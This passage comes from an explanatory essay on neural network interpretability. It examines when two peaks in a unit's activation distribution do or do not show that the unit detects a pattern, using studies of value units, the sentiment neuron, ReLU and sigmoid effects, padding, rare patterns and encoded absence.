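The clearest matches between peaks and patterns come from a much smaller network. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) trained a network with ten hidden units to classify 576 short logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", by type and validity.

The researchers then plotted each hidden unit's activations as dots along a line, as Dawson and Medler later did for mushrooms. In this jittered density plot, each dot has a random height so that the dots don't cover one another. The plot doesn't require choosing a bandwidth, but someone still has to decide where one band of dots ends and the next begins. For each band, the researchers looked for "definite features", meaning input bits with the same value throughout the band, or pairs of bits that always agreed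 or always differed.

In *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, Berkeley describes hidden unit 8, which had three clearly separate bands:

| Mean activation | Number of arguments | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 192 | the connective "or" |
| 0.11 | 192 | the connective "if … then" |
| 0.82 | 192 | the connective "not both … and" |

By the standards used for image classifiers, this unit is a perfect detector for "not both … and". A kernel density estimate (KDE) with a bandwidth of 0.1 would merge the two lower bands and show two peaks. Someone reading the peaks as "pattern absent" and "pattern present" would be right about the upper peak but would miss that the unit also distinguishes two groups within the lower one.

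Berkeley points out that unit 8 was not typical. Unit 3 had a band of 456 arguments near zero with no definite features, apparently all the arguments the unit was not sensitive to. The 12 arguments in another of its bands shared five properties, including the connective "or" and a negated first letter. These bands fit premise 2 well but premise 3 badly, because the populations differ in a combination of properties. Dawson and Medler's mushroom network is a harder case for the argument. One high-activity band contained both poisonous mushrooms with a foul or musty smell and edible ones that smelled of almond or anise, and the network could tell them apart only by combining that unit with another one.

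Bands are also easier to produce in this setting than in an image classifier. The inputs are bits, so a unit that gives weight to only two of them has at most four possible activations. The bell-shaped activation function also contributes, because its output is high near one value of the weighted sum and almost zero everywhere else. Berkeley also argued that the bands make networks look more like systems that manipulate symbols. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls this conclusion premature.

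### The sentiment neuron

The best-known unit with two peaks belongs to a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on the units' final values to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and found that one unit contributed far more than the rest.

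On IMDB film reviews, a histogram of this unit's values has two peaks, one for negative and one for positive reviews. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of them correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, that accuracy would put their means about 2.85 standard deviations apart, enough to leave an obvious valley between the peaks. Radford and colleagues also had evidence for premise 5. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the model generated new reviews, the reviews tended to have the corresponding sentiment.

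This is a strong case, but the histogram played a small part in it, because the researchers used labels to find the unit and plotted the histogram afterwards. The choice of reviews also helped to produce the valley between the two peaks. The labelled IMDB collection contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and leaves out those with middling scores, so a histogram for all reviews might look quite different.

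Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how much the unit matters. They trained classifiers with all the units, with all but the sentiment unit and with the sentiment unit alone, on four collections of reviews:

| Collection | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
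| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit made almost no difference. On the Stanford collection, 100 randomly chosen units usually gave a better classifier than the sentiment unit alone. These results refute Radford and colleagues' suggestion that almost all of the model's information about sentiment is in one unit. They don't refute the claim that the unit detects sentiment, which it does quite well by itself. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model itself relies on it.

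Two of their other findings bear on premises 3 and 4. When they trained the language model again, a sentiment unit appeared with the opposite sign, so values that indicated positive reviews in one network indicated negative reviews in the other. They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test example cut the accuracy of the classifier with all units from 91.76% to 52.17% on the Stanford collection. The final values seem to depend heavily on the last few words, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. If so, "positive review" is a slightly wrong name for the pattern, although the two peaks match it well.

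Later work studied directions in activation space rather than single units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that, in a range of models, a single direction captures most of the sentiment in a text. Such a direction can combine many units, none of which needs to have two peaks in its activation distribution.

### Separate densities for labelled images

Researchers rarely base a claim about a unit in an image classifier on one pooled density. They more often compare the unit's activations for one class or concept with its activations for other images, usually with summary statistics or box plots and occasionally with a pair of density curves.

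Comparing the activations of images with and without a pattern is a stronger test than looking at the pooled curve, because many different pairs of groups produce the same pooled curve. Suppose a unit has high activations for 500 of 1,000 images and low ones for the rest, giving two well-separated peaks, and 100 of the images contain a wheel. If 50 wheel images are in each peak, the unit carries no information about wheels. If all 100 are in the upper peak, it carries a lot, even though that peak also contains 400 images without wheels. The pooled curve is identical in both cases, but separate curves for images with and without wheels would show the difference.

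Plotting separate curves for images with and without the pattern can also reveal a detector that a pooled curve hides. Suppose activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 without the pattern and 4 with it. A threshold of 2 gives a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%. But if only one image in 1,000 has the pattern, the pooled density has a single mode. Separate curves, each drawn from 1,000 labelled images, would still barely overlap.

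The airplane unit in VGG-16, for which Bau and colleagues drew separate curves, is a less extreme example. If the two groups were normal with equal spread, its balanced accuracy of 85.6% would correspond to means about 2.1 standard deviations apart. Even if half of all photographs showed airplanes, the valley in the pooled density would be only about 1% deep.

*On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (2017) compares a unit's activations on a class with its activations on all other images using one number, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. When the class raises the activation, the distance equals the maximum informedness, since both are the largest difference between recall and false-positive rate. One unit had a high distance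 for the class "florist", but the image crops that activated it most showed colourful patterns that stood out from their surroundings. The images in the class had something in common that the label did not describe, so premise 3 still needed separate evidence.

Other studies bear on whether units behave like switches. Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, drew box plots of hidden units' activations for each of the ten digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most units were active for three digits or fewer. One of them stayed near zero for four digits but produced a wide range of activations for another, which looks less like a switch with two settings. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) fits a mixture of two normal distributions to each unit's activations within a class, then describes an image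 by which of the two each activation belongs to. This method assumes, without testing, that units have two states.

*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) tests something close to this. It converted the activations of a WideResNet, a wide version of ResNet, to "on" or "off" and measured the share of deer photographs for which each unit was on. If the units responded to whole classes, nearly all of these shares would be close to 0 or 1. The shares were close to 0 or 1 for units designed to be binary, but not for ordinary units. An ordinary unit could still detect antlers, since only some photographs of deer show them.

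Comparing activations between groups of images is a demanding test only if the groups must be well separated to pass. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) accepts a link between a unit and a visual feature if activations are significantly higher for images with the feature and Cliff's delta is at least 0.33, the usual cut-off for a medium effect. Cliff's delta compares every image that has the feature with every image that lacks it. It is the share of pairs in which the image with the feature has the higher activation, minus the share in which it has the lower one. For two normal groups with equal spread, a delta of 0.33 means that the means are about 0.6 standard deviations apart and the two curves share about three quarters of their area. Plotting a separate curve for each group makes this overlap obvious, whereas a p-value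 does not.

### The same plot before training

An untrained network can produce two peaks because some collections of images do not meet the conditions of Diaconis and Freedman's theorem. Suppose that half the patches in a collection are bright and half are dark, that each pixel's average value differs between the halves by two standard deviations, and that all other variation is independent from pixel to pixel. Random weights rarely add up to zero, so a change in overall brightness shifts the weighted sum. For about 32% of filters with random, normally distributed weights, the shift is large enough to give the pre-activations two modes. This proportion is about the same whether a filter has 75 weights or thousands.

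These peaks satisfy premises 1 to 3, since the two populations differ in brightness. But the peaks come from the images, not from anything the network learned. Labelled densities can mislead in the same way. If a collection's car photographs are mostly brighter than its boat photographs, many untrained units will give the two classes different activations, and a researcher could mistake one of these units for a car detector.

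To test whether training produced the two peaks, a researcher can run the same images through the network with its initial weights and record the same layer in the same way. The researcher can then compare the share of units with two modes before and after training, or the distance between the labelled densities, over several random initializations. If a unit has one peak before training and two after, training produced the second peak. If untrained units have two peaks just as often, the peaks are not evidence of a learned detector, although later layers might still use them.

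Bau and colleagues' random mixtures of trained units would make a useful second control. If the mixtures have two peaks as often as the original units, the peaks reflect how the images are arranged in the layer as a whole. If the original units have two peaks much more often, the case for studying those units one at a time is stronger.

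## Two peaks without a pattern, and patterns without two peaks

We can test the argument by constructing units whose workings we know exactly. Some of these units have activations with two peaks even though no pattern switches them on and off, while others detect a pattern almost perfectly with only one peak. Measurements suggest that most of these cases also occur in real networks.

### How a sigmoid splits one population

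Many older networks used a sigmoid where newer ones use ReLU. The sigmoid, y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any pre-activation z into an output between 0 and 1. The curve is steep around z = 0 and nearly flat far from 0, so it stretches the middle of a distribution and compresses the ends.

Suppose a unit's pre-activations across images follow a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 19.7% of them lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and only 2.8% lie between 3.5 and 4.5. The sigmoid maps the first band to outputs from 0.378 to 0.622 and the second to outputs from 0.971 to 0.989. The first band has seven times as many images, but its output range is thirteen times as wide, so the density near 0.98 is about twice the density at 0.5. By symmetry, the density is equally high near 0.02, so the plot of outputs has two peaks.

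To find when this starts, we divide the density of z by the slope of the sigmoid, which is y(1 − y), to get the density of the output. If σ² is the variance of the pre-activations, the logarithm of the output's density is

−z²/(2σ²) − ln y − ln(1 − y) + constant.

Its derivative with respect to z is −z/σ² + 2y − 1. Since 2y − 1 equals tanh(z/2), the density is level wherever

tanh(z/2) = z/σ².

One solution is always z = 0. The left side has a slope of 1/2 at zero and flattens out on either side, while the right side is a straight line with slope 1/σ². If σ² is at most 2, the two meet only at zero, and the output has one peak, at 0.5. If σ² is above 2, they also meet at one point on each side of zero. The output then has a peak at each of those two points and a minimum at 0.5. *Unit-log-symmetric models* (2022) derives the same equation and the same threshold, σ = √2.

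| Variance of pre-activations | Peaks of the output | Height at 0.5, relative to the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – |
| 4 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 52% |
| 9 | 0.0001 and 0.9999 | 4% |

The valley is a bad place for a threshold here because an output of 0.5 corresponds to a pre-activation of 0, the most common value. A threshold there splits the largest group of images with similar pre-activations.

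The output has two peaks only if the mean is close enough to zero. With a variance of 4, the mean must lie within about 1.07 of zero. Otherwise most outputs cluster at one end of the range.

A unit's outputs can have two peaks even if it has learned nothing. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Standard Logistic Activations is Feasible* (2017) treats a unit's pre-activation as normally distributed, assuming it sums many independent inputs. The weights then control the variance, and in the limit of large variance the output takes only two values. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) studies wide networks with random weights. Depending on the variances of the initial weights and biases, their outputs can stay in the nearly linear range, spread almost evenly or cluster at the extremes.

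In *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2022) compared activation functions by training groups of 30 fully connected networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, the outputs of sigmoid layers gathered near 0 and 1, while linear layers gave a bell curve and the pre-activations of ReLU layers were centred below zero. The researchers suggest that the sigmoid has an intrinsic bias towards bimodality. On CIFAR-10, the pre-activations of sigmoid layers were mostly negative and the outputs gathered near 0 with a tail to the right, as expected when the mean pre-activation is far from zero.

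These plots combine all the units of a layer across 30 networks, so they don't show that individual units had two peaks. The plot would look the same if half the units always gave 0.02 and the other half always gave 0.98. The calculation above also doesn't explain why, in the MNIST results, the pre-activations themselves tended towards two peaks from the fourth layer on. This happened possibly because the inputs to those layers came from other sigmoid units, many of them already near 0 or 1. Plotting pre-activations therefore removes the effect of a unit's own sigmoid, but not the effect of the sigmoids in earlier layers.

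### ReLU and the spike at zero

ReLU can add a peak to a bell curve too. Suppose a unit's pre-activations are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Then 15.9% of them are negative, and ReLU turns every one of these into exactly zero. The rest keep their values, with a peak at 1. A KDE replaces the zeros with a bump whose height depends on the bandwidth. For a large sample, the curve looks like this:

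| Bandwidth | Lower peak | Valley | Upper peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77, near 0 | 0.32, near 0.3 | 0.40, at 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.48, near 0.1 | 0.36, near 0.5 | 0.39, at 1 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 0.38, near 0.5 |

At a bandwidth of 0.2, the plot has two peaks that a reader might take for "pattern absent" and "pattern present", with a valley 8% lower than the smaller peak. Halving the bandwidth makes the valley deeper. Collecting more images wouldn't remove the second peak, because the zeros are a separate concentration of values, and with enough data the dip test would detect more than one mode. Yet the images at zero are only the lower end of one continuous population. An image with a pre-activation of −0.1 is closer to one at 0.1 than to one at −2, but the plot shows the images at −0.1 and −2 together at zero.

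For normal pre-activations, the false upper peak appears only if the mean is above zero, so the unit must be active for more than half of its inputs. If the mean is negative, the curve only falls above zero, so ReLU leaves a spike at zero and a tail. The curve unit 3b:379 and the monarch unit fc6.1199 are both inactive for more than four fifths of their inputs, so ReLU could not have given them a false upper peak from normal pre-activations.

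Units that are active about half the time are common in some networks. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) shows histograms for five randomly chosen units in a face-recognition network. About half of each unit's activations are at or near zero. ReLU would also set half the values to zero if they followed a bell curve centred on zero, so these histograms alone are weak evidence that the units detect patterns. Separate histograms for individual people are better evidence, because they show that some units were active in nearly all photographs of a given person, while others were almost always inactive for that person.

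### Units that respond to the edge of the picture

A 3 × 3 filter centred on a corner pixel extends beyond the image, where there are no values to multiply. Most networks therefore surround each layer's input with zeros, called padding. The jump from these zeros to the image produces the same kind of numbers as a real edge, and it occurs in the same place in every image.

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched for filters that respond to this border. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare each filter's outputs along each of the four sides of the map with its outputs in the centre. An ordinary edge detector would also stand out in this comparison, because the border always contains an edge and the centre often doesn't. So they also compared the border with only the most extreme values from the centre, and required a distance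 above 0.5 in both comparisons.

| Network | Padding-aware filters | Share of filters tested |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

These counts depend on the cut-off. At 0.4 instead of 0.5, ResNet-50 has 193 such filters. About three quarters of the filters respond to only one side of the picture.

A small share of filters can still mislead someone who screens a whole network for units with two peaks, since these filters are likely to be near the top of the list. In a 14 × 14 map, 52 of the 196 positions are on the border. Suppose a unit's outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 in the interior and 4 on the border. A plot of all positions then has two clear peaks, with 27% of the values in the upper one, or 49% if the map is 7 × 7. But every image contributes the same number of border positions,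 whatever it shows, so the peaks separate positions within each image and don't separate the images.

Recording only the maximum of each map would remove the lower peak in this example. It would also hide the problem, because the maximum would nearly always come from the border.

Leaving out the outermost positions is a better check, but it isn't always enough. One ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly along the second row from the top. Its 3 × 3 filter doesn't reach the padding from there, so information about the padding must come from an earlier layer. The distribution of the highest values from the centre of the unit's map had two peaks, near 0 and near 2. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced the zero padding with a mirror image of the nearby pixels, the second peak disappeared.

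Each 3 × 3 layer can carry the influence of padding one position further inwards. After three such layers at the same resolution, only the central 8 × 8 positions of a 14 × 14 map are unaffected, and padding in earlier layers reaches even further. Deep layers may have no unaffected positions. Mirrored padding is then the more practical test, although it gives the network inputs it never received in training.

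### Two kinds of image in one plot

A unit's density plot can also have two peaks because the image collection consists of two very different kinds of picture. Many units' plots may then have two peaks, and the peaks reveal little about what any one unit responds to.

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, found two such groups in ImageNet. They ran 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, through ResNet-152. In every layer, each image is a point with one coordinate per activation. They estimated the density of points around each image from the distances to its nearest neighbours, and looked for separate peaks in that density. They merged two peaks if the dip between them was too shallow to be reliable.

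| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | two, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | one |
| 97 to 142 | two, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| After 142 | many, first for groups of similar classes and then for single classes |

Artifacts here are man-made objects. They make up about 55% of ImageNet, and animals make up most of the rest. At layer 142, the two largest peaks contained 97% of the images.

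The two peaks match the split between animals and artifacts only loosely. Doimo and colleagues measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two ways of grouping the images are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The index reached 0.22, which for two groups of equal size would mean that about 73% of the images were in the peak that matched their kind, compared with 50% by guessing.

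These peaks are in the activity of whole layers, not single units. Two groups can be far apart in a layer even if no single unit separates them. Suppose 1,000 units vary independently, and each unit's mean differs between the groups by half a standard deviation. The group centres are then 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16, standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. But each unit's distribution has only one peak, because two peaks require a difference of more than two standard deviations. Doimo and colleagues' result therefore doesn't establish that any unit in ResNet-152 has two peaks, though it does mean that a unit aligned with the direction between the groups could have them.

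Such a unit would be easy to mislabel. Suppose its mean activation is 3 for animals and 0 for artifacts, with a standard deviation of 1, and that grass appears in 60% of the animal photographs and 10% of the artifact photographs. Grass has no effect on the unit, so the mean for animals is 3 with or without grass. But in a collection with equal numbers of animal and artifact photographs, the mean is 2.57 for images with grass and 0.92 for images without it. Someone who looked at the images in the upper peak might well call the unit a grass detector.

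The two peaks would correspond to a real difference between the images, so premise 2 would hold. The difference between animals and artifacts is also useful for classification. The error would be in premise 3, which names the pattern. Plotting the activations separately for animals and artifacts shows whether a candidate pattern still matters within each group. One can also match the groups so that grass is equally common in both.

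The light and dark images are a real example of a brightness difference that can give even an untrained unit two peaks. The network removed that division within its first 34 layers. In MNIST, most pixels are near 0 (black) or 1 (white), so a unit that gives most of its weight to one pixel can also have two peaks before any training.

Training still affects which groups appear in later layers. Doimo (2025) found a similar but more gradual sequence in a vision transformer, in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. In Image GPT, a model that learned to generate images without labels, the density peaks did not correspond to ImageNet's categories. Two peaks in the deep layers of a classifier may therefore come from both the images and the labels, which is one reason to test a unit on images from a different collection.

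### A good detector of a rare pattern

As already noted, a good detector can have only one peak when few images contain the pattern. A short calculation gives the limit.

Suppose the pattern occurs in 0.5% of images, and a unit's activations are normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 when the pattern is absent and 4 when it is present. A common measure of such a unit is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that the unit's activation is higher on a random image with the pattern than on a random image without it, so it is 0.5 for a useless unit and 1 for a perfect one. The difference between these two activations is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so the area here is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 4/√2, or about 0.998.

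Of 200,000 images, 1,000 have the pattern. A threshold of 3 gives 841 hits, 159 misses and about 269 false alarms. Gale and colleagues suggested that a reasonable detector should have, at some threshold, more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, and the unit easily meets this standard.

To count the peaks, let p be the share of images with the pattern. The slope of the pooled density is zero where

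(1 − p)/p = ((4 − x)/x) e^(4x − 8).

The right side is very large just above x = 0, so the equation always has a solution there, which is the main peak. The right side then falls, rises again to 73.3 at x = 3.73, and drops to zero at x = 4. A second peak therefore requires (1 − p)/p to be below 73.3, so p must be above about 1.35%. With p at 0.5%, the left side is 199, so the pooled density has one mode.

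At 2%, a second mode exists, but it is only about 2% as high as the first, so nobody would notice it on an ordinary plot. If the main peak were 10 centimetres tall, the second would be 2 millimetres tall, and the dip in front of it would be less than a tenth of a millimetre deep.

*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* gives the general rule for two normal populations with equal spread: besides the minimum distance of two standard deviations, the share of each population must lie within a certain range. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) puts the lower limit at roughly 20% for means that are three standard deviations apart. The same calculation for other distances gives:

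| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Area under the ROC curve | Smallest share with two modes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | never |
| 2.5 | 0.961 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 19% |
| 3.5 | 0.993 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1.35% |
| 4.5 | 0.9993 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.024% |

The number of peaks depends on how common the pattern is, unlike the area under the ROC curve. Monarch butterflies make up about 1 in 580 of the images that AlexNet classified correctly. A monarch detector would need a shift of more than 4.5 standard deviations to have a second peak, and even then that peak would be far too low to see. Most ImageNet classes are rarer than that, so a search for two visible peaks will miss nearly all detectors of single classes, however good they are.

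If labels are available, drawing equal numbers of images with and without the pattern solves the problem. For the unit with a shift of four standard deviations, the balanced plot has two peaks of equal height and a valley between them that is 73% lower.

Without labels, a logarithmic vertical axis helps by making a shoulder visible, although there is still no second peak at a base rate of 0.5%. The density falls by 85% between activations of 2.5 and 3.5, but by only 32% between 3.5 and 4.5. In a single normal population, the percentage drop would keep growing. The shoulder is a good reason to look at the images to its right, though the density of a single population with a long tail can also fall slowly.

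### Patterns that come in degrees

Rarity is only part of the reason 3b:379 has no second peak. Curves also vary continuously in how strongly they bend and which way they face, and the unit's activation varies with both. Since the images have no gap between "curve" and "no curve", we have no reason to expect one in the activations.

A unit can detect a category perfectly even when its activation distribution has no valley. Suppose that the degree of curvature in image patches follows an exponential distribution, with slight curves common and strong ones rare, and that a unit's activation equals the degree of curvature exactly. If someone defines "curves" as the most curved 5% of patches, a threshold at about three times the mean separates them from the rest without error. The unit would meet even the strict standard for a localist unit. Yet its activations have a single peak at zero and fall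 steadily from there, so the threshold comes from that person's definition of "curve" rather than from the shape of the distribution.

But continuous patterns can also give two peaks. Suppose a unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between a curve's orientation and the unit's preferred orientation, and all orientations are equally common. A cosine changes slowly near its highest and lowest values, so many orientations produce activations close to 1 or −1. About 14.4% of activations lie between 0.9 and 1, and only 3.2% between −0.05 and 0.05. The plot has two peaks even though the unit responds gradually and the orientations are evenly distributed. Mixing in patches without curves, or curves of different sizes and contrasts, would blur these peaks.

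Real units often seem to have a single peak. *Curve Detectors* credits Brice Menard with noticing that the activations of many units follow an exponential distribution. Zimmermann and colleagues provide some evidence that people can understand such units. When shown two images from the extremes of a unit's activation range, people chose the one with the higher activation about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All 15 GoogLeNet units they plotted had one peak, so most of the units that people could predict in that network presumably did too.

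People did much worse when the two images were less extreme. We would expect this if the pattern fades gradually, but also if the unit responds to several things at moderate levels. The share of values at or below zero in a unit's maps had little relation to how well people could predict the unit.

A pattern can also be missing from every unit's plot because no single unit represents it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a larger set. Some of these directions responded to curves that the well-known curve units do not detect. Suppose a pattern shifts activations by four standard deviations along a direction spread evenly over four units that vary independently. Each unit then shifts by only two standard deviations, so none of them can have two modes at any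 base rate, even though the sum of their activations separates images with the pattern from those without it very well.

### Which check removes which error

Two peaks are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a unit to detect a pattern. Most of the false readings have a fairly cheap check, and each check has a limit:

| Cause of the false reading | Check | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid or ReLU | Plot the pre-activations | Earlier layers can pass on two peaks of their own |
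| Border of the picture | Use interior positions only, or mirrored padding | In deep layers, few or no positions are unaffected |
| Two kinds of image in one collection | Plot each kind separately, or match them | Someone has to know which kinds to separate |
| Rare pattern | Balance the images, or use a logarithmic vertical axis | Balancing needs labels, and the axis may show only a shoulder |
| Pattern that comes in degrees | Plot the activation against the measured degree | Someone has to be able to measure the pattern |

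Rebalancing a collection of images can create a second peak as well as reveal one. If a unit's mean activation is four standard deviations higher on images with the pattern than on those without it, its activation distribution has one peak when 0.5% of the images have the pattern and two when half do. The balanced plot shows how well the unit separates the two groups, and the original plot shows how often each activation level occurs in ordinary use. A researcher who reports only the balanced plot should also give the pattern's base rate, because the unit's precision depends on it.

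## What high and low activations each stand for

Even if a unit's two peaks pass all these checks and come from two real populations of images, the upper peak may not mean "this pattern is present" and the lower one may not mean "nothing is there". A unit can be more active when a pattern is missing, which contradicts premise 4 of the argument. The lower peak can also correspond to a pattern of its own, and the upper peak can include images of several unrelated patterns. Either case contradicts premise 3.

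### Units that are more active when a pattern is missing

Suppose one unit in the classifier of cars and boats outputs 1 for images with a wheel and 0 for all others. A unit in the next layer has a weight of −5 on this wheel unit and a bias of 5, so it outputs 0 when there is a wheel and 5 when there isn't. If its outputs vary a little around these values, its density plot has two clear peaks and could look just like a wheel detector's, but the upper peak contains the images without wheels. Someone who looked at those images would mostly see boats and water, and might call the unit a water detector.

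*What is Missing?* calls this relation an encoded absence. By its definition, a unit encodes the absence of a pattern if adding the pattern to an image, with the rest unchanged, lowers the unit's activation. In the paper's construction, the unit has a negative weight on another unit that detects the pattern, and a source of positive input that keeps its activation up when the pattern is missing. The positive input comes from the bias in the example above, but it can also come from another pattern. For example, a unit with a positive weight on a fur unit and a negative weight on a snout unit is most active for fur without a snout.

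Training can produce the same arrangement. The researchers trained a tiny network to tell whether an image of scattered red and blue pixels also contained a green one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on a unit that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight on a unit that responded to green. That output averaged 0.22 for images without a green pixel and −0.11 after the researchers added one.

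They then looked for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner of each. Some patches were random, and others were the ones to which the unit responded most or least. These are the average activations over all units:

| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
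|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

In VGG-19, a random patch lowered the average by 10%, and a least activating patch lowered it by 68%. Least activating patches 64 pixels wide lowered it to −0.38.

Compared with random patches, the least activating patches caused a statistically significant drop in activation in all 512 units in VGG-19 and in 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. The size of the drop is better evidence than these counts, because the definition accepts any drop, however small, and the researchers chose the patches for their low activations. Nearly every unit whose activation varies will have some patches that lower it more than random ones do.

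The size of a drop in the average also needs careful interpretation, because the average includes negative pre-activations. Suppose a map has 196 positions with a value of 3, and a patch changes ten of them to −40. The mean falls from 3 to about 0.8. After ReLU, those ten positions are zero and the mean is still about 2.8, so the patch would have little effect on the next layer. A drop in the average could therefore come mostly from the patch's own positions, even if the response elsewhere in the image does not weaken.

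One experiment suggests that some of the suppression affects the network's answers. For each correctly classified image, the researchers took the unit in ResNet-50 that contributed most to the answer and pasted its eight least activating patches near the image's border. The answer changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. Many of the least activating patches probably changed the answer by showing parts of another class. When the researchers prevented every unit's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress activations, the answer changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

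A network that encodes the absence of a pattern can also make errors that people miss if they look only for patterns that are present. Researchers trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which all the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a colourful patch beside them. The network relied on the patch, and when tested on malignant lesions with a patch, it misclassified all of them. A standard remedy is to penalise the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". After this, the network still classified only 17% of these lesions correctly, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising both uses raised the figure to 43%.

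A label containing "not" doesn't show that a unit encodes an absence. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by searching for logical formulas, such as "fur and not dog", that match the regions where a unit is active. Such a formula can fit because the unit happens to be inactive wherever there are dogs, even if dogs don't lower its activation. *What is Missing?* reports an average of 2.51 in VGG-19 when patches of the patterns excluded by such formulas were pasted in, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units.

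### Inhibited or just not excited

ReLU makes it hard to tell whether a pattern suppresses a unit or simply fails to excite it. Take an invented unit that responds to Border collies and has negative weights on units for another breed, the Leonberger:

| Image | Positive input | Negative input | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leonberger | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
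| Border collie | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both dogs | 8 | −6 | 2 | 2 |

After ReLU, the wall and the Leonberger produce the same activation, and both belong to the lower peak. Their pre-activations differ. The Leonberger's effect is also visible after ReLU in the image with both dogs, where it cancels most of a positive input.

Looking at the images with the lowest pre-activations may not be enough to understand what inhibits a unit. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that because ReLU discards how negative a pre-activation is, training doesn't push a network to learn weights that produce very negative values. Negative weights are useful when they stop a unit from responding to something that would otherwise activate it. They therefore recommend studying images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at once, like the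 one with both dogs. For the curve unit 3b:379, some of these images contain a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and a curve facing the wrong way in another.

Their other reason is that people often can't make sense of the least activating images. In GoogLeNet's first layer, these images look like the most activating ones with the colours reversed, so orange above black becomes black above orange. In deep layers, the two sets seem unrelated. Hamblin and colleagues tested this with 48 people, using weighted combinations of units instead of single units. Each person saw six strongly activating images, then picked the most and the least activating of nine others. People could find the most activating image at every depth, but they were much better at finding the least activating one in the first layer than in the middle and late layers.

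*What is Missing?* largely avoids the objection about ReLU by pasting its patches into images that already activate the unit. It also reports that ResNet-50 units that matter for recognising a class often respond to parts of that class, while their least activating patches come from similar classes. Border collies activate one unit, for instance, and Leonbergers suppress it. This makes sense, since ruling out a similar breed helps more than ruling out a car. But the evidence is a few examples, and the researchers chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand for each. The full sets of eight show several different things, so Hamblin and colleagues' doubt about their meaning is still partly justified.

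### A different pattern at each end

The lower peak can also represent a pattern of its own. For the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in a language model, the lower peak contains negative reviews rather than reviews with no sentiment. Describing that peak as "positive review absent" would be accurate but very incomplete.

Neuroscientists have found something similar in the brains of macaques. They recorded hundreds of neurons in the visual areas V1 and V4, and trained networks to predict each neuron's response to more than a million images. Many neurons fired steadily even when the screen was plain grey. Some images raised their firing rate above this baseline, and others lowered it. A neuron's least activating images resembled one another about as closely as its most activating ones did, so low activity had a recognisable pattern too. The neuroscientists call this dual-feature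 selectivity, and they also found it in mice.

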